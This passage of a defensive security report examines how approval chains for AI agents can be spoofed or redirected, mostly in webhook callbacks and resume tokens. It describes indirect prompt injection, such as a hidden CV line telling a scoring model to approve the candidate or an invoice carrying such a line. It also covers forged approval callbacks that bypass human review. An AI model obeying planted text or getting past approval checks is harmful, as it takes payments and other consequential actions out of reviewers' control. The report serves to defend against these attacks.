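# Callback spoofing and workflow redirection in automated approval chains

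## How an automated approval chain works

An approval chain is the series of steps that a privileged request passes through between proposal and execution. The request might be to pay an invoice, delete customer records or merge code into a live product. Requesters should not approve their own requests, so the chain sends each request to a reviewer and carries it out only if the reviewer approves. In an automated chain, software sends the request, waits for the answer and carries out the approved action.

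The party requesting approval is now often software too. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an AI agent as at least one generative model plus surrounding software that gives the model tools to act with. An agent can contain sub-agents and run with little or no human oversight. NIST asked for evidence on human controls, including approvals for consequential actions.

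This report covers two ways an approval chain can fail. In callback spoofing, someone sends the waiting workflow a reply that it wrongly accepts as the reviewer's. In workflow redirection, the request goes to a reviewer, queue or path other than the one policy requires, though the reply may be genuine.

### The parts, and a $48,000 payment

Suppose a company's accounts agent reads a supplier's invoice and requests a $48,000 payment to the supplier. Company policy requires two approvals for any payment above $10,000, first from a finance controller and then from a treasury officer. Each is an approval hop, a step at which the chain sends the request to one reviewer and records the decision.

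The example is invented, but firms have begun to use agents this way. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BILL, Visa and Billtrust had launched a live pilot in which AI agents start and complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' portals. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. The two hops in the example keep two people between the invoice and the bank.

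| Part | Receives | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester (the accounts agent) | The invoice | What to ask for: payee, bank account, amount | A proposed payment |
| Routing policy | The proposed payment | Who must approve it, and in what order | The request, addressed to the controller and later to the treasury officer |
| Queue | The addressed request | Nothing | The request, when the reviewer opens it |
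| Approver | The request and the evidence for it | Approve or reject | A decision |
| Callback | The decision and a reference to the waiting workflow | Nothing | Both, back to the workflow |
| Executor | The payment and the recorded decisions | Whether the approvals are complete and still hold | An instruction to the bank |

How strict the route should be depends on the action. The Amazon Web Services design guide *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a baseline in which agents read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter review. Fixed rules should ultimately determine which tier applies, because a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent could be manipulated into choosing a lenient one.

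In some designs, the agent finds the reviewer itself. *A2H* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents that need to reach people, gives the example of an agent that is investigating a server crash and queries a registry for the service's owner. The registry returns an engineer's identity and a Slack address for urgent messages. Anyone who can edit that registry entry can therefore change who reviews the agent's next request without modifying the agent.

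An approval covers less than it may seem to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between authority, permissions, grants and approvals. Authority is the whole range of resources a person or program may reach and effects it may produce, while a permission is one specific allowed operation. A grant hands part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. So the controller's approval moves this payment past one hop, but it gives the agent no standing right to pay suppliers. An approval can also stop being valid before the agent acts on it. The paper notes that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message already waiting in a queue.

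The executor is the component that holds the credentials and carries out the approved action. Its separation from the approver is relatively recent. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of merging code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Before agents, the person who approved a merge typically held the login session that authorised it, so one credential tied the approval to the merge. Now an agent's process may hold the credential while a person reads the change somewhere else, so the merge can go through without that person's approval.

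*HGC* (2026) addresses this problem by splitting the end of the chain into deciding, admitting and sending. Admission creates a durable record that allows one attempt. Immediately before sending, a trusted component checks again that the authority and approval are still valid and that there is no hold, then irreversibly uses up the right to send. Suppose the treasury officer approves the $48,000 payment at noon and withdraws the approval at 12:05, while the payment is still queued. The second check stops the payment, which a system relying only on the noon decision would have sent.

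### One approval, step by step

Reviewers take hours or days to answer, so a chain usually works asynchronously. The workflow saves its place, stops, and resumes when a message arrives. This message, called a callback, comes from an outside system and reports a result or a decision. A webhook is a web address that accepts callbacks as HTTP requests, the kind of message a browser sends when it loads a page. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives a reference number for the pending approval and can work on other tasks until the callback resumes the suspended one.

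AWS Step Functions, a service for running multi-step workflows, has a well-documented version of this pattern. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes the mechanism, and the design guide describes how to add a human reviewer. For the $48,000 payment, the pattern works as follows.

1. The request reaches a step that needs the controller's approval. Step Functions generates a task token for that step, and the workflow puts the token into a message and pauses. The task token is a resume token: a secret value that identifies a paused workflow and lets its holder continue it.
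2. The message travels to an approval application, for instance through a queue, an email or a webhook.
3. The application shows the controller the payment. AWS recommends storing the full context before notifying anyone, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, and showing it in the same authenticated interface where the reviewer decides.
4. The controller approves or rejects. The application then calls Step Functions on the controller's behalf and returns the token with the outcome. The application holds the credentials for this call, and the controller normally never touches Step Functions.
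5. Step Functions matches the token to the paused step, and the workflow continues. Here it moves to a second waiting step, with its own token, for the treasury officer. Only after that approval does the executor pay.

The fourth step relies heavily on the approval application. AWS's *SendTaskSuccess*, the reference page for the call that reports a successful outcome, lists two required fields, the output and the task token, neither of which identifies the reviewer. The application's credentials show which program made the call, but the workflow receives the controller's name only if the application writes it into the output. Even then, the name is only as reliable as the application's login check.

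In AWS's tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, the workflow emails the reviewer two links, one to approve and one to reject, each carrying the token. The web endpoint behind the links requires no authorisation, so anyone who has a link can use it. The result records approval by a particular email address, but the template fills in that address when the developer deploys it, so the record is the same whoever clicks. The email gives the reviewer the name of the workflow run but no information about the action. AWS's design guide calls for an authenticated interface, full context and a log of each reviewer's identity, so the tutorial shouldn't be read as AWS's advice on production systems. But developers copy tutorials, and this one omits most of the safeguards that would make the pause for approval an effective control.

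A webhook often adds one more component. cloudonaut's *AWS Step Functions* describes a workflow that waits for GitHub to report the progress of a job. When the workflow pauses, a small function stores the task token in a database. GitHub later calls a webhook, and a second function looks up the stored token and uses it to resume the workflow. GitHub never receives the token, so the secret stays inside the system. The second function must therefore check whether the message came from GitHub and determine which stored token belongs to it.

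Chains also need a rule for requests that nobody answers. A Step Functions task can wait for up to a year unless the developer sets a shorter limit, and it fails with a timeout error when the limit passes. AWS recommends sending timed-out requests to a second reviewer or a manager, or defaulting to a safe outcome, typically blocking the operation. Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* automatically rejects a request after 24 hours without a decision. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* waits seven days for approval of an expense and then stops with an error, with an optional reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24. Rejecting and stopping both fail closed, meaning that the chain refuses the action when a check is missing, broken or inconclusive. Escalation instead changes the reviewer, so a careless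 escalation rule can send the $48,000 request to someone the routing policy would never have chosen, even with no attacker involved.

### Four questions about every reply

When a callback arrives, the chain has to answer four questions correctly before it acts:

- Who sent this reply?
- Which request does it answer?
- May the sender approve that request?
- Is the action about to run the one that the sender approved?

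Answering one of these questions correctly does not answer the others. Anyone on the internet can send messages to a public webhook, so the chain needs proof of origin, usually a cryptographic signature. Even if the controller really did send an approval, it may have been for a $480 order for printer paper that was waiting at the same time. Only a link between the reply and one paused request, which the resume token supplies, keeps that approval from releasing $48,000. Even when the link is sound, the reply might come from an accounts clerk with a valid login but no power to approve payments, or from the controller answering at the treasury officer's hop. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

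In the *A2H* example, the agent suspends itself before restarting a production cluster, then restarts it after receiving the value TRUE. The agent cannot answer any of the four questions from that value alone, so it relies entirely on what the messaging layer verified before delivering the value.

Even when the reply is flawless, a workflow may still carry out an action that was rejected. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They started with 5,606 public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting applications, of which 267 contained a built-in waiting step. They picked 100 with approval paths clear enough to interpret and ran them with outside services intercepted. In 59, they could compare an approval and a rejection of the same action. Rejection prevented the action in 55 of those workflows, and the action went ahead in the other four.

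Three of those four never checked the reviewer's answer. Whatever the reviewer chose, one sent a customer a response, one queued a video to be created and one published a social media post. The fourth did enter its rejection branch, but that branch wrote the status "Approved". All four had an approval step, so an audit that only looked for one would have passed them.

Four in 59 is about 7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 16 percent. The researchers chose public workflows that were easy to read, so the figure is a poor guide to how often company systems fail. It does show that the fault can occur without an attacker. The fault doesn't require a badly behaved model either. In a separate test by Deng and colleagues, three language models each faced 100 rejections and carried out none of the rejected actions.

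### Where an attacker can stand

Four positions matter for approval chains, and they differ mainly in what the attacker can touch.

An outsider who can reach the webhook has no account and no access to the company's systems, and can only send messages to an address. A chain that reliably establishes who sent each reply blocks the outsider.

An ordinary user of the system is harder to exclude because the login is real. They can submit requests, may receive approval messages that were misdirected or forwarded, and can send replies that pass any check of where they came from. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, puts dishonest users and stolen accounts in the same class because in both cases the adversary tries to get an agent to do something beyond the account's authority. The system therefore needs to check whether this user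 may approve this request.

An attacker can exploit an approval chain without touching it, through a document that an agent reads. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, calls this adversary a malicious content provider and notes that they need not be a user of the system. The adversary could be a supplier who sends an invoice or anyone who can alter it on its way. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the same figure an external adversary and points out that the planted material can be plain data rather than instructions, such as a false value for a sensitive financial parameter. If an invoice shows the wrong bank account number, the controller and the treasury officer may both approve it, and the chain may answer all four questions correctly, but the money still goes to the wrong account because the approvers agreed to what the invoice showed. Only checking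 the account number against an independent record would catch the error.

A compromised agent inside the chain starts with the most access. It holds working credentials that other components already trust, and it may be a delegated agent, which acts with authority passed to it by a person or another agent. If its job is to carry requests to reviewers or bring decisions back, it can misdirect the requests or misreport the decisions. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a list of leading risks from a non-profit security community, includes both abuse of identity and privilege and spoofed messages between agents that misdirect whole groups of them.

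Tallam's model also limits what all these attackers can do. They can read and plant content, manipulate tool output and try to replay or forge credentials, but they cannot forge a signature without the key, and they do not control the component that makes policy decisions. The assumption about policy decisions is important because an attacker who can rewrite the routing policy doesn't need to forge anything. The chain will send the $48,000 request wherever the new rule points.

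### Confused deputies and prompt injection

Neither the ordinary user nor the supplier can pay an invoice directly, so each has to go through a program with more authority. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using that authority on their behalf.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered story from the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output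 overwrote the file and the billing records were lost.

Hardy argued that no line of the compiler's code was at fault. The compiler drew some authority from the user and some from its own licence, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output in a file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and nobody could give it one for the billing records without already having it.

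An approval application is the same kind of deputy. In the AWS tutorial, the function behind the emailed links has permission to resume waiting tasks and is not restricted to one workflow. It uses that permission as directed by whoever opens a link. A safer function would act only within the authority of the person who had logged in. Tymshare's compiler lacked this separation between its own authority and its user's. Tallam observes that chains of agents multiply the problem because every agent acting for a series of delegators is a potential confused deputy.

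Prompt injection is the form of this problem specific to language models. It occurs when a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had direct access to the system. An invoice can contain a hidden line of this kind too.

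David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct the common comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which an attacker's data runs as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because databases can keep commands and data apart. A language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, with no built-in line between the two. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. Training and filters can make an attack harder, but it is more dependable to limit what the model can do with ordinary, rule-based software around it, and to cut its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. By that rule, an agent that has just read a supplier's invoice should have no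 more power over the company's bank account than the supplier has.

It is less clear how much damage prompt injection does in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications puts it first, though a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP argues that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger. In either case, OWASP's design advice takes little enough effort to be worth following. It recommends that designers assume planted text will eventually get past the model and restrict what the model can then reach.

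The accounts agent may therefore propose the $48,000 payment and do nothing more. Planted text can then produce a bad proposal, but the controller and the treasury officer still have to approve it. The protection weakens if the agent can also supply the amount that the routing policy compares with the $10,000 threshold, or choose which controller receives the request. If the company replaces the controller with a second language model that reads the same invoice, one planted sentence can reach both the requester and the approver.

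## Checking who sent a callback

Allowing the accounts agent only to make proposals achieves little if an outsider can send the approvals. Anyone can post a message to a public webhook, so the sender attaches a proof that only someone with a secret could have made, and the receiver checks it before acting on the message.

### Signing with a shared key

The usual proof of who sent a callback is a message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender attaches this code, or tag, and the receiver computes it again from the message that arrived. If the two tags match, someone with the key produced the message and nobody has changed it since.

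Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, defined the construction that webhooks commonly use. It relies on a hash function, which turns input of any length into a value of fixed length that changes unpredictably when the input changes at all. With H as the hash function, K as the key and m as the message, the tag is:

HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

The symbol ‖ joins two strings and ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or. The constants ipad and opad turn one key into two different ones, for the inner and outer hash. If the tag were a single hash of the key followed by the message, using the common hash function SHA-256, somebody who had seen one message and its tag could add text to the end and work out a valid tag for the longer message. The outer hash prevents this.

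HMAC-SHA256 is this construction with SHA-256 as H. Its tags are 32 bytes long, and Krawczyk and colleagues strongly discourage keys shorter than the hash output. They also recommend choosing keys at random and replacing them periodically, to limit the damage if one leaks.

The sender also has to decide what goes into m. A common choice, set out in the open specification Standard Webhooks, is to join the message identifier, the timestamp and the raw body with full stops. Zapier, which makes software for connecting applications, documents this format, and Standard Webhooks' *The Webhook Standard* lists OpenAI among the compatible senders. Anthropic's *Subscribe to webhooks* describes headers for an identifier, a timestamp and a signature on callbacks from its hosted agents, including the one sent when an agent is waiting for input such as permission to use a tool.

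For the controller's decision on the $48,000 payment, the exchange runs like this.

1. The approval application writes the decision as the message body, gives the message a unique identifier and notes the time.
2. It joins the identifier, timestamp and body, computes the tag under the shared key, and sends all four to the workflow's webhook.
3. The receiver takes the body exactly as it arrived and recomputes the tag. Zapier's *Verify signatures* warns developers not to parse the body and write it out again first, because that can change the bytes and break a genuine signature.
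4. The receiver compares the tags in constant time. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first wrong character, so its speed can reveal how much of a guess was right. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* tells developers never to use a plain equality operator here.
5. The receiver checks that the timestamp is close to the time on its own clock, usually within five minutes.
6. It looks up the identifier in a store of those it has already accepted. If the identifier is new, the receiver records it and passes the body on.

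Written as a rule, with s for the tag that arrived, t for the timestamp and W for the width of the window:

accept ⇔ (K is set) ∧ (s = HMAC(K, id.t.body)) ∧ (|now − t| ≤ W) ∧ (id ∉ Seen)

All four conditions must hold. The first looks too obvious to write down, but PraisonAI's developers left it out, with the results described below.

### The rule applied to the $48,000 payment

Suppose the approval application signs the controller's approval of payment 4471 at 12:00:00, with the identifier msg-501. The window is 300 seconds. The receiver stops at the first condition that fails.

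| Message | Arrives | Tag matches? | Age | Identifier new? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original approval | 12:00:02 | Yes | 2 s | Yes | Accept and record msg-501 |
| A copy that names payment 4472 instead | 12:00:30 | No | Not checked | Not checked | Refuse |
| An exact copy, soon after | 12:02:00 | Yes | 120 s | No | Refuse |
| An exact copy, late | 12:20:00 | Yes | 1,200 s | Not checked | Refuse |
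| A late copy with a new timestamp | 12:20:00 | No | Not checked | Not checked | Refuse |

The altered copy fails because the tag is computed from the body. Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript, shows this in its documentation with a working server that accepts a tag sent with its original body and rejects the same tag when one word of the body changes.

The exact copies are replays, in which somebody resends a valid message that has already been used. Their tags are genuine, so the HMAC check alone would accept them forever. The time window stops the late one. Svix, a company that sells webhook software, explains that an attacker can't get around the window by updating the timestamp, because the tag covers that too. But a captured message still works for a few minutes, and only the store of identifiers prevents its reuse during that time. The window also depends on accurate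 clocks, since a receiver whose clock has drifted will reject genuine approvals.

How long the store must keep an identifier depends mostly on the sender's retries. If the store deletes it too early, the receiver could mistake a legitimate retry for a second decision. The rule accepts timestamps up to five minutes ahead or behind, so an exact copy can pass the time check for at most ten minutes, but a retry can arrive later with a new timestamp. Anthropic makes up to three attempts to deliver each event, each with a new timestamp but the same identifier. Paddle, a payments company, may retry up to 60 times over about two days.

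The receiver should also save the identifier and the decision in one indivisible step. If it saves the identifier first and crashes before saving the decision, it will discard the retry as a duplicate and lose the decision. If it saves the identifier last, it can accept two copies that arrive together.

The store works only if the identifier is trustworthy and stable. An optional phone-call extension for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, met neither condition when handling callbacks from the telephone service Twilio. *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026), an entry in the software company GitLab's public database of security flaws, reports that the extension took the identifier from a header that the signature did not cover, so an attacker could make an old message look new by changing only that header. The repair tied the identifier to authenticated parts of the message. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32053*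 (2026) describes a second flaw, in which the extension generated a random event identifier each time it parsed a message and so could treat a repeat as a new event.

Not every sender signs an identifier and a timestamp. GitHub computes its signature from only the secret and the payload, so a receiver of its webhooks has to use something inside the payload to recognise a repeat, or it will make OpenClaw's first mistake.

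### What other kinds of proof establish

HMAC is one of several ways to check a sender, and the alternatives prove different things.

| Method | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-key signature (HMAC) | A holder of the key signed this exact content | Which holder, since the receiver has the key too |
| Public-key signature | The holder of the private key signed this exact content | Whether that key belongs to a sender the workflow should accept |
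| HTTP Message Signatures | The holder of a key signed the listed parts of the message | Everything in the parts not listed |
| Mutual TLS | The machine at the other end of this connection holds a particular private key | What happened to the message before or after this connection |
| Address allowlist | The connection came from a listed network address | Who caused the machine there to send the message |

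A public-key signature uses two related keys. The sender signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Unlike with HMAC, the receiver can't create signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) points out that an attacker who takes over the receiving side of a shared-key system can impersonate the sender. In the payment example, a compromised webhook receiver that held the HMAC key could forge approvals from the controller with valid tags. If it held only the public key, it could still misreport a decision to the next component, but it could not produce a signed approval for that component to check. Public-key signatures seem worth the extra setup when the callback releases money. Standard Webhooks allows for them, and pkg.go.dev's *Standard Webhooks Implementation in Go* (2025) documents a library that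 supports both HMAC-SHA256 and the public-key scheme Ed25519.

*HTTP Message Signatures*, also known as RFC 9421, is a format for signing parts of a web message with either a shared secret key or a public-private key pair. The sender lists what the signature covers, such as the request's method, its destination and chosen headers. Software between the sender and receiver often makes legitimate changes to a message, such as adding headers, and the signature stays valid if it doesn't cover the parts that change. The receiver has to decide which parts the sender must sign and refuse any message whose signature covers less, because a signature that covered nothing would fit any message.

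Under RFC 9421, the sender puts a hash of the body into a header and signs the header, not the body itself. Backman and colleagues warn that the receiver must check both the signature and the hash, because otherwise an attacker could replace the body, leave the header alone and still pass the signature check. This matters for approval callbacks because the decision is in the body. The format also provides optional creation and expiry times and a nonce, a value unique to each message, so a receiver can apply the same kind of time window and store as before.

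TLS encrypts connections to addresses that start with "https". Usually only the server presents a certificate to identify itself, but in mutual TLS the sender presents one too. The sender's certificate is strong evidence of who opened one connection, but a callback may cross several. Many companies end the TLS connection at a gateway, which passes the message to the workflow over a new one. The workflow then relies on the gateway to identify who connected, so it must refuse messages that arrive by any other route. Signed callbacks still need TLS, because a signature does not encrypt the message. Backman and colleagues note that TLS also keeps an attacker from capturing signatures to replay.

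An address allowlist is the weakest of the five. If a provider sends every customer's webhooks from the same machines, the recipient can't tell from the address whose account produced a message. Paddle recommends that customers reject webhooks from outside its published addresses, but it also signs its webhooks. An allowlist is still useful for reducing unwanted traffic. Miggo's *CVE-2026-54308* reproduces advice from n8n, the workflow tool, to restrict webhook access to trusted sources if an immediate upgrade was impossible. The advice included a caution that this would not fully remove the risk.

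### How messages got past the check

That advice came with one of a series of 2026 advisories about forged callbacks. The flaws fall into four groups by cause. Most involve messages that start a workflow or go to an agent, rather than a reviewer's reply to a paused request, but an approval callback arrives through the same kind of webhook and needs the same check. The next section covers a flaw in n8n's own approval gate.

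An n8n trigger starts a workflow when an outside message arrives. GitHub and the customer-support service Zendesk can both sign their webhooks with HMAC-SHA256, but n8n's triggers for the two services did not check the signatures, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mqpr-49jj-32rc* (2026) and *GHSA-38c7-23hj-2wgq* (2026). Anyone who knew a workflow's webhook address could start it with data of their choice.

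n8n's trigger for Stripe, a payments company, came closer to working. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-21894* (2026) describes, the trigger created and stored a signing secret when it registered the webhook, then never used the secret to check a message. A stranger could have reported a payment that no customer had made. OSV's *GHSA-jf52-3f2h-h9j5* (2026), from another public database, rates this flaw 6.5 out of 10.

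That was in January. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54308* (2026) listed the Stripe trigger again, along with the trigger for Microsoft Agent 365, because neither validated incoming requests. The entry doesn't explain why the Stripe trigger appears a second time. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted no exploitation in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54308* (2026), but it did so one day after the record's publication, which is too early to be much reassurance.

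PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, had the same gap in its webhooks for the email service AgentMail. An attacker could fake an incoming email, including the sender's address, and set an agent to work on it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw at 8.6 in *CVE-2026-61436*.

GitLab's *GHSA-x92v-rpx6-p6cw* (2026) describes the signature-checking code in PraisonAI's bots for the messaging service WhatsApp and the project tracker Linear as correct, but the bots ran it only if their settings contained a secret. A fresh installation had none, so the bots treated every message as genuine. An attacker who could reach the WhatsApp webhook could then write as any sender. If a bot sought approvals by chat, a forged message from the controller's number might have counted as an approval.

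GitLab's *GHSA-fc26-m9pf-v56q* (2026) reports a small test of the Linear bot. With no secret set, an unsigned message reached the agent, and the bot tried to post the agent's answer to Linear with its own credentials. The only sign of trouble was a warning in the log at startup. With a secret set, the bot rejected messages with a missing or wrong signature and accepted one with a valid signature. To make the bots fail closed, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53154* recommends that, when there is no secret, they reject every webhook and refuse to start unless the operator deliberately chooses a clearly named insecure mode for development.

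**Letting the sender choose the verifier.** AutoGPT, a platform for building and running AI agents, uses different code to verify webhooks from each provider. It chose the verifier from the provider name in the webhook address, without checking that the webhook belonged to that provider. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72922* (2026), one provider had inherited a default verifier that did nothing. An attacker could therefore name that provider in a request to someone else's webhook, bypass the secret protecting it, and run the workflow with its owner's authority, which makes this another confused deputy problem.

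The patch compares the provider in the address with the one AutoGPT stored for that webhook and rejects a mismatch, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-72922*. RFC 9421 takes a similar approach to signature algorithms. A message may name one, but the RFC encourages receivers to set the algorithm in their own configuration so that an attacker can't substitute another. A default verifier that rejected everything would have been a sensible second barrier in AutoGPT, because a developer who forgot to write a real one would have noticed at once.

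**One option switched verification off.** Developers often test webhooks on their own computers through a tunnel, a service such as ngrok that gives a local program a public address. The local program sees a different address, which can break signature checks that depend on the public one. OpenClaw's phone-call extension had a compatibility option for this situation. When turned on, it let the extension accept messages without a valid Twilio signature. OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) stresses that the extension and the option were both off by default. If someone enabled both and exposed the webhook, outsiders could submit false call events or flood the agent with requests.

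After the repair, the option no longer skips the signature check. It only lets OpenClaw trust forwarded headers that arrive from the same computer, so it can reconstruct the public address and verify the signature. This limit matters because a client can write those headers too. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* covers a related flaw in which forwarded headers could undermine verification behind a proxy. The fix was to ignore them unless the operator had explicitly trusted the source.

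The table below lists the fixed releases and the severity scores under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| Software | How a message avoided the check | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n, GitHub trigger | No verification | 1.123.15 and 2.5.0 | 4.0 |
| n8n, Zendesk trigger | No verification | 1.123.18 and 2.6.2 | 4.0 |
| n8n, Agent 365 and Stripe triggers (June) | No verification | 2.25.7 and 2.26.2 | 7.2 |
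| PraisonAI, WhatsApp and Linear bots | No secret set | 4.6.59 | 8.6 |
| AutoGPT | Address chose the verifier | 0.6.70 | 8.2 |
| OpenClaw, tunnel option | Option disabled verification | 2026.2.14 | 4.8 or 6.5 |

The scores are a poor guide to which flaw matters most. OpenClaw has two scores because GitLab's *CVE-2026-29606* (2026) rates the attack as complex and OSV rates it as simple, with every other input the same. GitLab's entries for n8n's GitHub trigger and for the June flaw both describe an attacker who needs only the webhook's address, but the first rates the attack as complex and the second rates it as simple. No score accounts for what a particular workflow does next, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet or paying a supplier.

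### Testing with messages that should fail

In these cases the cryptography was usually sound. GitHub and Zendesk had working signature schemes that n8n did not check, and PraisonAI's WhatsApp and Linear bots had correct HMAC code. The surrounding code let messages reach the workflow unchecked, so a longer key or a newer algorithm would not have prevented any of the four kinds of failure.

Backman and colleagues explain why testing misses such mistakes. A web message is still a valid web message without its signature, so a program can ignore the result of verification and process the message anyway. If a developer tests only with good signatures, every test will pass even if the program checks nothing. Backman and colleagues recommend also testing with invalid signatures, and the comparison in the PraisonAI advisory shows how little work this takes.

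The payment workflow's developers could run further tests based on the four causes. If they remove the key from the settings or send a message under another provider's name, the workflow should refuse the message. It should also refuse any unsigned message as they turn on each debugging option in turn, and it should act only once if they deliver the same valid approval twice. They need to run these tests against the system as the company has deployed it, because PraisonAI's and OpenClaw's faults depended on settings that a test of the verification function alone would miss.

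Design can also make the check harder to skip. Anthropic supplies a helper function that verifies and parses a webhook in one step, and raises an error if the signature is wrong or the message is more than five minutes old. A developer who gets events only through this function never handles an unverified one. The developer could still bypass the function and read the raw request, but would have to do so deliberately, whereas a separate verification call could be left out by accident.

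### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A valid signature on the callback for the $48,000 payment shows only that someone with the approval application's key signed it. A thief using the controller's account would also get a valid signature, so the signature doesn't prove that the controller made the decision. If the application is compromised, any false approval it sends will also pass the signature check.

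Nor does the signature by itself settle which paused request the approval answers, or whether the reviewer had authority over this payment.

A callback's content may also be out of date by the time the workflow reads it. Anthropic does not guarantee that events arrive in order, and its webhooks contain only the event type and an identifier, so the receiver has to fetch the current details. OpenAI's *Session webhooks* tells developers to retrieve an agent session's current state before starting computing resources. The callback from an approval application could likewise report only that payment 4471 has a decision, and the workflow would then fetch the decision over its own authenticated connection. A forged callback would then cause an unnecessary lookup but no payment, and the workflow would detect whether the controller had since withdrawn an approval.

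After fetching the current state, the workflow must still interpret it correctly. OpenAI cautions that an "idle" event means only that a session is ready for more input, and that the agent's last turn may have failed. Even a completed turn can contain failed tool calls. An approval chain can similarly misread a signed notice that a review has closed as meaning that the reviewer approved.

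## Matching a callback to the request that is waiting

After the workflow verifies that a callback came from the approval application, it still has to match the callback to the right paused request. Online shops faced the same problem long before AI agents requested payments, and several got it wrong even though they checked who had sent each message.

### Genuine payment notices for the wrong order

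*How to Shop for Free Online* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) examined shops that took payment through PayPal, Amazon Payments or Google Checkout. The shopper places an order with the shop and pays on the payment company's site, and the payment company tells the shop that the money has arrived. The pending order corresponds to a paused workflow, and the payment notice to a callback. The attacker was an ordinary shopper who could send any message to either site but couldn't intercept traffic between them.

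Wang and colleagues set out a rule for when a shop may mark an item as paid. The shop must own the item, and the shopper's money must be guaranteed to reach the shop's own account. The payment must be for exactly one unit of that item and equal its price. Two widely used shop programs, NopCommerce and Interspire, broke this rule even when the payment company's notices were authentic.

| Shop program and payment service | What the shop failed to check | What a shopper could do |
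|---|---|---|
| NopCommerce with PayPal Standard | Whether the amount paid equalled the price | Pay $1.76 for an item priced at $17.76 |
| NopCommerce with Amazon Simple Pay | Whether the money went to this shop | Pay a seller account of their own and have the shop's order marked as paid |
| Interspire with PayPal Express | Whether the successful payment belonged to this order | Pay for a cheap order and have an expensive one marked as paid |
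| Interspire with PayPal Standard | Whether the notice named an order | Use one payment notice for many orders of the same price |

The Amazon case is the closest to a modern approval chain. Amazon signed its notice and NopCommerce verified the signature. The notice was true, but it described a payment to a different seller. NopCommerce found a pending order with the same order number and marked it as paid. Amazon saw no harm in notifying one seller about another's payment, but the shop assumed that every notice it received concerned its own sales. Wang and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was keeping the right connections between fields in different messages, rather than protecting each field of a message.

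The vendors fixed all the flaws. Wang and colleagues also ran a formal verification tool, which searches for ways to break a stated rule, on part of Interspire's code. The tool found every flaw they had found there by hand, plus some they hadn't expected, but it couldn't rule out attacks that needed longer sequences of messages.

### Why a resume token works like a key

An approval chain can use a resume token instead of an order number to match a callback to the paused request. The callback returns the token, which both identifies the request and gives permission to continue it. This makes it a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can use it. If the controller forwards an approval email containing the token, or a server writes the token to a log, anyone who reads the email or the log may be able to release the payment.

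Six properties limit what a holder can do with a token.

| Property | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable | An outsider guesses the token of a waiting payment |
| Single use | A second copy of an approval releases a second payment |
| Expiring | A token in an old mailbox still works months later |
| Tied to one workflow | Approval of a $480 printer-paper order releases $48,000 |
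| Tied to one step | The controller's token also satisfies the treasury officer's hop |
| Tied to one channel | A token issued for filling in a form works as an approval |

If R is the record that the workflow saved when it issued the token, the rule for accepting a callback is:

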